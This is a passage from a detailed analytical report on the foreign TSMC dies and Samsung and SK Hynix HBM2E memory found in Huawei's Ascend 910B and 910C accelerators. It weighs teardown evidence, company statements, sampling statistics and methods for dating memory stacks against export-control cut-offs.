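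All three come from outside TSMC, and they may share sources. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers, which fits the reported size of the possible fine, but one number could easily have been worked out from the other. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said he had not been able to validate the $500 million figure personally.

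Even the lower figure would be a very large order. About 80 dies of 666 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer:

- area of the wafer ÷ area of the die = 70,686 ÷ 666 ≈ 106
- after subtracting about 26 for the incomplete dies around the edge ≈ 80

Making 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers, and more in practice because some dies on every wafer are defective. SMIC would have struggled to make that many. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity at 20,000 wafers a month and estimated that around 20 percent of its dies worked. At those rates, SMIC would get 16 good dies from each wafer and would need about 180,000 wafers. That is nine months of its entire 7-nanometre output, leaving no capacity for phone chips.

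SemiAnalysis converts the stock into 800,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two, which together use up the 2.9 million.

In its account of the CSIS report, Tom's Hardware accepted that Huawei had obtained TSMC dies but disagreed about which ones. It argued that TSMC had made the original 910 die for Huawei's intermediaries in 2023 and 2024, that SMIC made both the 910B and the 910C, and that the 910C had only one logic die. The teardowns contradict this, since TechInsights found TSMC silicon in both the 910B and the 910C. The theory also makes TSMC's failure to notice much harder to explain, because TSMC had made the 910 die for Huawei itself until 2020, whereas it might well have missed a new design under an unfamiliar name.

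### The 910C and TSMC's statement of October 2025

On 25 August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received a 910C and finished its initial analyses, which it released to early-access subscribers. The public notice did not name any manufacturers. On 3 October, TechInsights said in a statement to Bloomberg (2025) that it had found parts from TSMC, along with Korean memory, in "multiple samples" of the 910C.

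This is better public evidence than there was for the 910B, because TechInsights reported it under its own name and examined more than one sample, though it did not say how many. The result was also what one would expect from a package of two 910B dies.

TSMC responded that the 910C hardware appeared to contain dies that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology." It added, "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then." TSMC also repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

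"Since then" refers to October 2024, the month of the first teardown and of the break with Sophgo. Some coverage tied the phrase to September 2020 instead. GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung'* reported that, according to TSMC, the parts came from wafers produced before September 2020, then quoted the sentence about the halt without its mention of October 2024. The article combined two separate TSMC claims, one about when TSMC last sold to Huawei and the other about which die was in the 910C.

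The difference matters because a purchase before the 2020 deadline would have been legal, while one through Sophgo in 2024 needed a US licence.

TSMC's account rules out the earlier date, at least for the design as a whole, because TSMC said it stopped manufacturing this chip after October 2024, four years later. TSMC also cut off Sophgo, which was then placing orders, and it would have had no reason to do that over dies it had sold directly to Huawei in 2020.

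The age of the design is weaker evidence and isn't conclusive on its own. CSET found the 910B in server products as early as 2022, and Bloomberg noted that Huawei might have designed it, or even ordered it, before the restrictions. A new chip takes a long time to go from finished design to product on sale, so one that appeared in 2022 could have been ready for manufacture in 2020.

The Sophgo explanation also doesn't fully account for that early debut. Epoch AI dates the purchases through Sophgo to 2024, and Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's production for the intermediaries in 2023 and 2024. If those dates are right, the dies in the first 910Bs came from another source. SMIC could have made them, or TSMC could have made a batch before the deadline. Alternatively, Sophgo's orders may have started earlier than these accounts suggest. The teardown of one card sold under the 910B name is not enough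 to determine which explanation is right.

TSMC's statement is also open to doubt because the company had good reason to want the 910C die to be an old one. A newer die would have meant that its controls had failed again after Sophgo. Patel, Nishball and Xie had reported a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company. Finding the same design in the 910C does not support the rumour. But a design can stay in production for years, so the match cannot show when TSMC made a particular die. Unless the part itself has a readable date, dating it depends mostly on TSMC's assurance that it halted production.

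### Why other samples may contain SMIC dies

Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that by April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They concluded that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs.

How strongly this supports their conclusion depends on the number of samples, which they did not give. Suppose investigators had examined five accelerators chosen at random and found TSMC dies in all of them. SMIC could still have made the dies in as many as 45 percent of all units, because at that share the chance of drawing five TSMC units in a row would be 5 percent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With only two samples, the limit rises to 78 percent. The actual samples were not random, because investigators took whatever units they could get outside China, possibly several from the same production run.

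Which foundry's dies a teardown finds also depends on when the chip was made. SMIC began to increase its output of 910B dies in the third quarter of 2024, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, and finished accelerators reach buyers some time after their dies are made. Units that investigators had by early 2025 would therefore mostly date from a period when TSMC's dies were plentiful and SMIC's were scarce. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count dies from both foundries in Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025. They expected the TSMC stock to run out within nine months of September 2025, so a 910C from the second half of 2026 is much more likely to contain SMIC silicon than the ones TechInsights opened.

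Huawei sells the accelerators under the same names whichever foundry made the dies, so a buyer cannot identify the foundry from the label. A lab could identify it from the die's layout, because Huawei would have needed a separate layout for each foundry's process.

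## Teardown findings on the memory

The 910C samples with TSMC dies also contained HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix. The public evidence on this memory comes almost entirely from a short statement that TechInsights gave to Bloomberg. More is public about the dies, because TSMC said which die it believed was in the 910C and when it had stopped making that die, and its break with Sophgo pointed to a buyer. Neither memory maker has released comparable information.

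### HBM2E from two makers in the 910C

Citing TechInsights, Bloomberg Law reported on 3 October 2025 that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in "two different samples" of the 910C.

The wording probably means that one 910C had Samsung memory and another had SK Hynix memory. It could also mean that each sample contained both, but chip companies normally fill a package with stacks from a single supplier so that height, timing and heat output match.

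Either way, Huawei had two makes of memory that worked in the 910C. This was technically feasible because HBM2E follows an industry standard and both companies make it from 16-gigabit DRAM dies, eight of which form one of the 910C's 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI describes the Samsung memory in Huawei's stockpile as mostly eight-die HBM2E stacks. With a standard interface, a stack sold for one company's processor can work with another's, so the supplier did not necessarily know which chip its memory was for, although Bloomberg noted that manufacturers typically make HBM to go with a specific processor. Huawei would still have needed to test each maker's stacks with its own die.

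TechInsights has not published several details that would help outsiders interpret the finding:

- how many 910Cs it opened in total (the public phrase is "multiple samples")
- where and when it bought them
- the part numbers on the memory dies
- any date codes
- how many of the eight stacks in each package it identified

The firm's subscribers may have some of this. In November 2026 its web page *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* still directed readers to the sales team or the subscriber login.

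TechInsights has published more detail about the memory in Huawei's phones. In a public note on the Pura 70 Ultra, a 2024 model, it said the phone's Samsung DRAM matched a part it had first seen in the Galaxy S23+, which went on sale in February 2023. This suggests Samsung was already making the part by early 2023. For the 910C, the public has only the names of two memory makers and the memory's generation, which both companies made for years.

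### The 910B's memory

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the maker of the 910B's memory, at least in English. TechInsights says it analysed the 910B's package and dies in 2024, so it may well know who made the memory. But the people who described its unpublished report to Bloomberg that October spoke of the TSMC processor, and CSET named no memory supplier in its review of technical documentation.

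Even so, the memory was almost certainly foreign, because only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could supply HBM2E in volume when the 910B appeared in 2022. The 910C finding makes the two Korean companies more likely than Micron, since a 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package and Huawei could probably have used the same stacks in either. No one has published the marks on a 910B's memory, so its maker can only be inferred.

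### How Samsung and SK Hynix replied

SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it "ceased all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions were placed in 2020" and was committed to complying with export rules. Samsung said it "continues to strictly comply" with the US rules and has no business relationships with "entities outlined in the regulations".

Neither company disputed that the memory was its own. This does not confirm the identification, but both could have asked TechInsights for the die marks to compare with their own designs, and had good reason to object if TechInsights was wrong.

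The replies from SK Hynix and Samsung cover only their own dealings, not what a customer or distributor might have done with memory after buying it. SK Hynix's more specific reply, if accurate, rules out direct sales to Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, but Huawei could still have kept stacks from before then or bought them later from someone else. Samsung did not name Huawei or give a date. A company that had sold HBM to a Chinese distributor in 2024 could truthfully have made Samsung's statement, whether or not the distributor passed the memory on.

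SK Hynix had given a similar answer two years earlier. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Analysis Firm*, TechInsights took apart several Huawei phones in 2023, including the Mate 60 Pro, and found SK Hynix chips made after 2021. SK Hynix said that it had not dealt with Huawei since the sanctions and was investigating. If TechInsights had dated the chips correctly and SK Hynix was telling the truth, Huawei must have got them through someone else. SK Hynix's 2025 denial, even if true, is therefore weak evidence that Huawei had not recently bought its HBM. The two cases differ, though, because many distributors handle phone memory, whereas HBM has few buyers and a large order is harder to disguise.

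Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, made during a weeklong holiday in China. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory.

### How far two samples generalise

Suppose that TechInsights had picked its two 910Cs at random from all those Huawei had made. As with the logic dies, the 95 percent bound on the share p with foreign memory is the value at which the observed result would have a 5 percent chance:

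- p² = 0.05
- p = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

If two randomly chosen 910Cs both had foreign memory, that would establish with 95 percent confidence only that at least 22 percent of all 910Cs had it. Ten such samples would raise the minimum to 74 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take 59.

The bound depends partly on the statistical method. If every foreign share from zero to 100 percent is assumed equally likely at the start, then after two foreign samples there is a 95 percent probability that the true share is above 37 percent, and the average estimate is 75 percent. Two 910Cs contain 16 stacks, but counting stacks instead of packages would not help much. If Huawei fills each package from a single supplier, the other seven stacks in each package add almost no information about the rest of its production.

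The samples are even weaker evidence of how Huawei's supply divides between the two makers. If s is Samsung's share of the 910Cs with Korean memory, the chance that two randomly chosen units have memory from different makers is 2 × s × (1 − s). That chance is above 5 percent for any s between about 3 and 97 percent.

The result is therefore compatible with Patel and colleagues' view that Samsung supplied most of China's HBM. They estimate that 11.4 million of China's 13 million foreign stacks, or 88 percent, came directly from Samsung. If SK Hynix had made all the others and Huawei's 910Cs contained the same mix, two random samples would include one with each company's memory about 22 percent of the time, so finding SK Hynix memory in one of two samples is only mildly surprising.

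The samples were almost certainly not random, for the same reasons as with the logic dies, and they came early in the product's life. The 910C entered mass shipment in 2025, and TechInsights had completed its first analyses by 25 August, so those analyses could not have included units from later in the year. If Huawei used its imported memory first and Chinese memory as it became available, early samples would overstate the foreign share. The two samples might have come from the same seller, although their different memory suggests they were not from one uniform batch.

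Evidence about Chinese production narrows the range much more than the samples do. Epoch AI's model allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an Ascend, so the memory in any 910C that TechInsights had by late August would have come from wafers started by late March. In April, SemiAnalysis wrote that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, was "still a year away from ramping any reasonable volume" of HBM, in a passage reposted on the SemiWiki forum under the title *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*. It was therefore very likely, even before the teardown, that the memory in those first samples was foreign. The teardown identified its makers and generation.

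A rough calculation suggests that most of the memory stacks needed for 910Cs made in 2025 were foreign. Patel and colleagues put that year's production at 653,000 910Cs, which would need about 5.2 million stacks. They expected CXMT to make around 2 million stacks in 2026. Even if CXMT had made that many a year early and all of them had gone into 910Cs, about 62 percent of the stacks would still have been foreign. The real share was probably much higher, because Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had "not shipped much HBM".

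Epoch AI reaches a similar view, but it adds limited independent support because it takes its estimates of CXMT's wafer capacity from SemiAnalysis and cites the teardown as evidence that the 910C used Korean memory. If SemiAnalysis had badly underestimated that capacity, Epoch's figures would have the same error.

Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, provides partly separate evidence. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site 163.com, describes it as the first with HBM that Huawei developed itself, which implies that the 910C relied on other companies' memory. Epoch AI doubts that the new memory is really HBM, because an image said to show the 950PR places the memory modules too far from the logic dies. It thinks Huawei probably used something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of DRAM. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and Huawei would have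 had little reason to accept that compromise if it had plenty of Chinese HBM.

Nearly all the 910Cs made in 2025 therefore probably contained foreign memory. The evidence is weaker for those made in 2026. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei would use Chinese HBM in the faster 950DT and its remaining foreign stock in the 910C.

The US government had also acquired 910Bs and 910Cs by April 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp. It has not published any findings about the memory in them.

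### China's listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg reported the 910C findings, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. It uses the list to restrict foreign organisations it considers a threat to its sovereignty, security or development interests, or accuses of discriminating against Chinese companies.

The full order appears in Japanese translation in CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), a briefing from a Japanese centre that advises on export controls. The order has 14 entries, most of them for defence and drone companies. The entry for TechInsights names ten legal entities, including its Korean, Japanese, European and US subsidiaries. The order bans the listed organisations from taking part in imports or exports involving China and from making new investments there. It also bans organisations and individuals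 in China from doing business or cooperating with them, and in particular from sending them data or sensitive information. CISTEC observes that earlier listings mainly used the trade and investment bans, and thinks China added the ban on supplying data with TechInsights in mind.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the listed organisations of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusation applied to whom. The last fits TechInsights best, since the firm identified a TSMC die in the 910B before the US acted against Sophgo. The order was made under a provision that lets the authorities list an organisation directly when they consider the facts clear. Neither the order nor the ministry's statement included any evidence.

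Neither text mentions Huawei or the 910C. The timing suggests a connection, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* suggests that the firm's work on Huawei was the main reason. But an order covering 14 organisations may have been in preparation before 3 October, and TechInsights had been publishing awkward findings about Huawei since 2023. The listing is also poor evidence of whether the findings were right, because the ministry did not dispute them and a government might punish a lab whether or not its work was accurate.

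The listing appears to be still in force. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) gives no revocation date, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) shows the measure as active. China relaxed some other listings in November 2025 after trade talks with the United States. It removed measures against some US companies that it had announced on 4 March and extended a suspension of others from 4 April, according to China Daily's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025). These changes did not cover the October order, and no news of a later removal has appeared.

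The listing makes samples harder to obtain but does not stop teardowns. A Chinese dealer can no longer lawfully sell an Ascend card to TechInsights or its subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware expects that TechInsights can still examine and report on Chinese products it acquires, because the firm is outside China. By December 2025, after the ban, TechInsights was advertising an analysis of Huawei's new Kirin 9030 chip.

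Phones, however, are much easier to get than accelerators. Anyone can buy a Mate phone in a shop and carry it abroad, whereas an Ascend usually comes in a server or on a card sold to a business, and the seller may want to know who is buying. The ban is likely to matter more, then, for the 910C and its successors. It could also push TechInsights towards resellers outside China and second-hand equipment, which would make its samples less representative. That equipment would tend to be older, and so the least useful for finding out whether Huawei has started to put Chinese memory in its accelerators. The October order does not name SemiAnalysis, which runs the STEEL lab, or Yole Group, so Chinese sellers can still deal with both under its terms.

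## What the parts can show about when they were made and bought

The 910C samples contained Samsung and SK Hynix memory, but whether the supply was legal depends on when the memory was sold. Huawei could buy HBM directly until mid-September 2020, and other Chinese companies generally could until the end of 2024. TechInsights has published no dates for the memory. The memory's generation and the accelerator's sale date still put some limits on when the memory could have been made and sold, and marks or stored records on the parts could narrow that range considerably.

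### Four dates that are easy to confuse

A memory stack in a Huawei accelerator has four relevant dates:

- design, when the maker finished the circuit
- manufacture, when the maker produced the dies and stacked them
- first sale, when the maker delivered the stack to its first customer
- arrival, when the stack reached Huawei or a company that packages chips for it

These always come in the same order, and two later events complete the sequence:

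design ≤ manufacture ≤ first sale ≤ arrival at Huawei ≤ packaging of the accelerator ≤ sale of the accelerator

Buyers often order chips before anyone has made them, so "sale" here means delivery.

The layout of a die identifies its design, and a mark or stored code can give the part's week of manufacture. But nothing on the stack shows when it was first sold or when it arrived, the two dates that matter most under the export rules. Investigators can only place those dates between manufacture and packaging.

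After the 910C teardown, KevinK wrote in *TechInsights Teardown*, a thread on the SemiWiki forum, that Huawei was relying on memory it had stockpiled in 2020. The memory's manufacturing date is one way to test that claim, because HBM2E was a new product in 2020.

### How long Huawei could have bought HBM2E directly

Samsung (2020) launched its 16-gigabyte HBM2E stack on 4 February and expected to begin volume production in the first half of the year. That forecast doesn't establish when production began, but Samsung had evidently delivered some stacks by the summer, because Smith (2020), in *SK Hynix*, wrote on 2 July that Samsung had been the first company to ship HBM2E. On the same day, SK hynix (2020) announced that it had started full-scale mass production of its own HBM2E, ten months after announcing its development.

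Taking 15 September as the last day for sales to Huawei, the time available was:

- SK Hynix, from 2 July: 75 days, or about 11 weeks
- Samsung, if volume production began on 30 June: 77 days, or 11 weeks
- Samsung, if it began on the day of the launch: 224 days, or 32 weeks

The 32 weeks for Samsung are generous, since it described volume production as still to come. The 11 weeks for SK Hynix may be generous too. Epoch AI allows five months from starting an HBM wafer to finishing an Ascend, and much of that time goes into making the memory. If SK Hynix's announcement meant that it had started its first large batches of wafers, few would have become finished stacks by mid-September. If it meant that SK Hynix was already producing finished stacks, Huawei could have bought some.

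Direct purchase was therefore possible, but probably not on the scale that Huawei later needed. To buy the roughly 5.2 million stacks for its 2025 output of 910Cs directly, Huawei would have needed:

- 5.2 million ÷ 32 weeks ≈ 163,000 stacks a week
- 5.2 million ÷ 11 weeks ≈ 473,000 stacks a week

Even at the lower rate, supply would have had to start in a new product's first week and go entirely to one customer. The total is also 40 percent of the 13 million foreign stacks that Patel and colleagues think China obtained. HBM was still a small business at the time. According to Wang, Samsung had dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because it saw limited demand. Even in 2023, the whole HBM market was worth only $4 billion.

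Huawei also had less reason to stock up on HBM2E than on older memory, because the accelerator it was selling in 2020, the original 910, used HBM2. CSET first found the 910B, which uses HBM2E, in documents from October 2022, and thought it unlikely that Huawei marketed the chip to outsiders before early 2023. Huawei may have been designing the 910B and buying parts for it in 2020, but it would have been buying them more than two years ahead.

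So old stock bought directly can't explain most of the memory in Huawei's 910Cs, but it could explain the memory in a particular sample. A few thousand stacks from the summer of 2020 would fill hundreds of accelerators, and TechInsights reported Korean memory in only two.

### The latest possible date

TechInsights had received a 910C by 25 August 2025. The memory in that unit must have reached Huawei earlier, probably by several weeks at least, since someone had to package and test the chip and get it to Canada. HBM2E launched in early 2020, so the memory could have been made and bought between then and the middle of 2025, a span of more than five years that covers all three legal periods.

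The limit is more useful for the 910B, because TechInsights released its findings on that chip in October 2024, before the HBM rule existed. The memory on that card must have reached Huawei before the rule took effect, whoever made it. The same would be true of the memory on any 910C that investigators could show was finished by the end of 2024.

The limit is looser for newer accelerators. A 910C packaged in late 2026 could contain memory made in any year since 2020. The accelerator's design date doesn't help, because Huawei can keep putting newly made stacks into an old design.

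### Package marks, lot codes and die revisions

Electronic parts often have a date code printed on the outside, usually a year and a week. On an accelerator, that code generally refers to the packaging. Micron explains that HBM2E makers ship a tested bare stack, which the customer then has a packaging company join to the processor. The date on the finished package is therefore the latest possible date for the memory inside, which could be years older. Huawei held another chip, the Qingyun laptop's processor, for three years.

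Factories also track lots, which are batches of wafers that go through production together. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a chip that stores its lot number, its wafer number and the die's position on the wafer, all written during the first test. An engineer could use those numbers to find out when the wafer was made, but only with access to the factory's records.

Even if nobody outside the factory knows when a lot was made, matching lot numbers would show that the memory in two 910Cs dates from about the same time. If a maker numbers its lots in order, a lab could also estimate when a 910C's stack was made by comparing its lot number with those of stacks from Nvidia accelerators whose dates it knows.

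Die revisions can also help date a part that has no date code. Memory makers change their dies over a product's life to fix faults, raise yields or move to a newer manufacturing process. A lab can recognise a revision from the part number on the die or from small differences in the layout. If the revision first went into production in 2022, the stack was made in 2022 or later.

The process generation of the Samsung dies in the 910C could be enough to rule out a direct purchase in 2020. According to Samsung's launch announcement, its first HBM2E stacks used dies from the "1y" generation of its DRAM process. If the dies in the 910C came from a later generation, they would probably be too new for Huawei to have bought them before the cut-off. If they were 1y dies, the purchase date would remain uncertain, since Samsung could have continued making the same die for years.

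Some dies also carry a printed year. It usually refers to the design or the masks rather than the week of production, so it gives another earliest possible date for when the die was made.

### The identification register

The most precise evidence may be in a register, a small store of data inside the stack. The HBM standard published by JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, requires every stack to have one for identification, and the 2015 revision makes it 82 bits long. The relevant fields are below, with an invented example of a Samsung stack made in week 20 of 2023.

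| Field | Length | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 4 bits | 0001 | Samsung (SK Hynix is 0110, Micron 1111) |
| Plant | 4 bits | depends on the maker | Where the maker produced it |
| Year | 8 bits | 00001100 | 12 years after 2011, so 2023 |
| Week | 8 bits | 00010100 | Week 20 |
| Serial number | 34 bits | different for every stack | One of about 17 billion possible numbers |

The other fields describe the stack itself, such as its capacity and height.

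The 2015 revision is older than HBM2E, so it can't by itself prove that HBM2E stacks have the same register. But Cadence, which sells software for checking chip designs, lists device identification among the functions its HBM2E models support, so HBM2E stacks very probably have the register, though later revisions may have rearranged some of its fields.

The date is also somewhat uncertain, because the standard calls it the year and week of manufacture without defining which step counts as manufacture. A maker could enter either the week it assembled the stack or the week it tested it. The DRAM dies would be older in either case, since they have to exist before the maker can stack them. The difference would matter only for a date close to one of the legal cut-offs.

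A microscope is no help in reading the register in the way the standard describes. The lab has to do it electrically:

1. Power up and initialise the stack.
2. Send the identification instruction through a serial test port.
3. Have the stack copy the 82 bits into a chain of storage cells.
4. Move the bits out of the chain, one for each tick of the test clock.

At the port's top speed of 50 million ticks a second, the last step takes less than two microseconds. A computer can do this while the memory is in normal use, without losing any data.

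The stack therefore has to work well enough for its base die and test circuits to respond when powered, though some of its memory cells could be faulty. A lab that has dissolved the package in acid or cut the stack in half can no longer use this method. The standard doesn't specify how makers store the numbers. If they use tiny fuses, someone who knew where to look might be able to read them from images of the die, but that layout is proprietary.

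Getting access to the port is probably harder than reading it. Inside an accelerator, the memory sits under a lid and connects to the logic die through the interposer. Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021) describes the startup steps for a comparable product, a network chip with HBM2 in the package. The operator checks the temperature and turns on the memory's power, and then the driver software starts the clock, the interface circuits, the memory controller and the memory itself. On an Ascend, the lab would rely on Huawei's software for most of this, and that software may not show users the stack's identification.

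A direct-access port also connects the memory to contacts on the outside of the package. Broadcom says the port is for factory tests. JEDEC lets each memory maker decide what those contacts do, so an outside lab would need documentation from Samsung or SK Hynix, or a lot of time to work out their functions itself.

A lab with several accelerators could try to read the register on one before taking it apart. TechInsights had more than one 910C, but it hasn't said publicly whether it tried this.

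### Testing three explanations

There are three main explanations for the Korean memory in the 910C:

- Direct purchase: Huawei bought it from the makers before mid-September 2020.
- Purchase through others: another company brought it into China between then and the end of 2024, and it later passed to Huawei.
- Late entry: someone brought it into China after 31 December 2024, when exporters had to comply with the HBM rule.

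All of these are plausible. Huawei stockpiled other chips in 2020. Wang refers to earlier reports that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM2E. Wccftech mentions "grey channels" that might still supply some foreign HBM, and Epoch AI considers how much Huawei could gain by smuggling more of it. A part sold directly to Huawei after 2020 would look the same as one bought through others. SK Hynix denies having made such a sale.

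The table shows which explanations would survive each possible observation. The first row is the only one that corresponds to a published finding.

| Observation | Direct purchase | Purchase through others | Late entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, with no date | possible | possible | possible |
| Memory dated July 2020 | possible | possible | possible |
| Memory dated 2023 | excluded | possible | possible |
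| Memory dated 2025 | excluded | excluded | possible |
| Memory dated 2023, in an accelerator packaged in mid-2024 | excluded | possible | excluded |

HBM2E with no date does count somewhat against direct purchase, because the window was so short. It does almost nothing to separate purchase through others from late entry. Bayes' rule shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under purchase through others ÷ chance of the observation under late entry)

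Finding HBM2E in a 910C does little to show when the stacks entered China. Huawei designed the chip for HBM2E, so a lab would expect to find it whether the stacks arrived in 2022 or 2025. Suppose that before the teardown someone thought purchase through others was four times as likely as late entry, and ignored direct purchase. Finding HBM2E would leave those odds at about 4 to 1. If HBM2E had become harder to get by 2025, so that the chance of finding it under late entry was only 0.9, the odds would rise to 4.4 to 1, and the probability of purchase through others would rise from 80 percent to about 82 percent.

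A 2023 date code would rule out direct purchase. It could also shift the odds between the other two explanations, but how far depends on what smugglers were selling. Suppose that 30 percent of the stacks that came through others were made in 2023, compared with 10 percent of those that entered late. The odds that a stack came through others rather than entering late would then rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. But if the stacks that entered late were mostly old stock from warehouses outside China, 30 percent of them could also be from 2023, and the date code would leave the odds at 4 to 1. Nobody has published the real shares.

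An early manufacturing date doesn't rule out a late purchase, because a stack can be stored for any length of time before it is sold. A stack made in July 2020 could have gone straight to Huawei that summer, or it could have gone to another company, sat in storage for five years and entered China in 2025. The second route is less likely, but the part would look the same either way.

A late date is much stronger evidence, since Huawei can't have received a stack before it was made. One genuine stack dated 2025 would show that Korean HBM had reached Huawei after the rule took effect, but not how much had, or whether the maker knew.

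Purchase through others is the hardest explanation to prove because the memory must be too new for a direct purchase in 2020, and the accelerator must be old enough for its memory to have arrived before 2025. The last row of the table meets both conditions. A lab could date the memory from the register and the accelerator from the mark on the package, although someone could have altered that mark. A dated purchase record for the accelerator would be more reliable.

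Even then, the part alone would not identify the intermediary. Its serial number might, if Samsung or SK Hynix recorded which customer received each stack. TSMC traced the 910B's die to Sophgo by matching its design to a customer's orders. Samsung and SK Hynix sell the same stack to many customers, so they would need the serial number or at least the lot number. Neither company has published the results of any such search.

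## Company records, trade data and reporting on how the memory reached Huawei

Samsung and SK Hynix have not released sales records that would show who first bought the memory in the 910C samples, so outsiders rely on press reports, a research firm's estimates and the accounts of Taiwanese companies. This evidence suggests that most of Huawei's Korean memory passed through other companies after 2020, but none of it traces the stacks that TechInsights examined.

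### Stockpiling in 2024

In 2024, before the US restricted HBM sales to China, press reports said Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM2E. Ray Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* refers to these reports and names Huawei and Baidu among the buyers.

The buyers had plenty of warning. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that the US government "telegraphed the bans on HBM for nine months", which would put the first signals around March 2024. The following year, TechInsights found Samsung HBM2E in a 910C. This only modestly supports the reports, because the 910C needed HBM2E and Samsung was an obvious supplier. The reports do not explain the SK Hynix memory in the other sample.

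They also treat Huawei and Baidu alike, although selling HBM to Huawei needed a US licence at the time and selling it to Baidu generally did not. If Huawei was adding to its stock in 2024, it probably did so through someone else, since Samsung says it has no business with companies under restriction. The memory that Chinese companies stockpiled did not necessarily all go to Huawei, since Baidu designs its own accelerators and would have wanted memory for them.

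### The estimate of 13 million stacks

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. By their account, Samsung had failed to get its memory into Western accelerators, so it sold to Chinese customers, who "funneled this inventory to Huawei".

The firm has published little about how it reached these figures. It credits the accompanying charts to itself and to "company reports" without naming the companies. It does not break the total down by buyer, year or generation of memory, so outsiders cannot check it.

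SemiAnalysis has also described the 13 million stacks in two ways. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had stockpiled that many before any ban on HBM. By September SemiAnalysis was using the same number for all the HBM China had procured, including memory from other suppliers and by other methods of shipment. The two totals should differ, because other Chinese companies also need HBM and SemiAnalysis itself reported that memory kept arriving after the ban. Rounding could hide a small difference. But if Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers took a substantial part of the 13 million, Huawei's own stock was well below that number.

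### Whether Samsung could have shipped 7 million stacks in a month

Patel and colleagues say that Samsung provided 7 million of its 11.4 million stacks in December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM rule and the compliance deadline. But they also write that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter", so the 7 million figure may cover October to December.

Samsung does not publish the number of stacks it makes, but the number of wafers it would have needed can be estimated. A 16-gigabyte HBM2E stack contains eight DRAM dies. If each die has about the same area as the stack, which The Next Platform put at 100 to 125 square millimetres, a standard wafer holds between 640 and 510 of them. That gives:

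- 7 million stacks × 8 dies = 56 million dies
- 56 million ÷ 640 ≈ 88,000 wafers
- 56 million ÷ 510 ≈ 110,000 wafers

The real requirement would be higher, because some dies are defective and some stacks fail during assembly.

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce 257,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026, just under 15 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. To make the 7 million stacks in a single month, Samsung alone would have needed wafers equal to 5 to 6 percent of that total, all processed on the specialised lines that HBM requires. It would also have been using those lines for an old generation of memory while trying to sell newer ones.

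Samsung is therefore very unlikely to have made 7 million stacks in December. HBM also takes months to make, so Samsung must have started the wafers for December's shipments well before the rule came out.

Samsung could have shipped that many from stock it had built up in advance. The table shows how the requirement falls if Samsung spread production over a longer period.

| Production period | Stacks a month | DRAM wafers a month, before losses |
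|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 million | 88,000–110,000 |
| 3 months | 2.3 million | 29,000–37,000 |
| 9 months | 0.8 million | 10,000–12,000 |

Nine months is about as much warning as Patel says the industry had. At that pace the figure is believable, particularly if Samsung had memory that Western customers did not want. But Samsung or its distributors would have had to hold millions of finished stacks until close to the deadline, or Chinese customers would have had to order early and take delivery late. Either is possible, but SemiAnalysis has not published evidence of either.

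At an assumed $150 a stack, 7 million stacks would have cost about $1 billion, and sales of that size should be noticeable in Samsung's results for the quarter and in South Korean export statistics. Until someone publishes a comparison with those figures, the estimate is better evidence of a rush to buy before the deadline than of exactly how many stacks arrived in December.

Such a rush would fit the 910C teardown, because Samsung stacks that entered China in December 2024 could have been in accelerators by the following summer, when TechInsights had its first sample. SemiAnalysis attributes only 1.6 million stacks to other suppliers and other methods of shipment, so any SK Hynix memory in Huawei's stock would have to come mostly from that smaller group.

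### CoAsia, Faraday and memory attached to cheap processors

The rule left Korean memory another way to reach China after the deadline. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia Electronics, which they described as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. SPIL, a packaging company, joined the memory to a cheap logic die for Faraday. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory.

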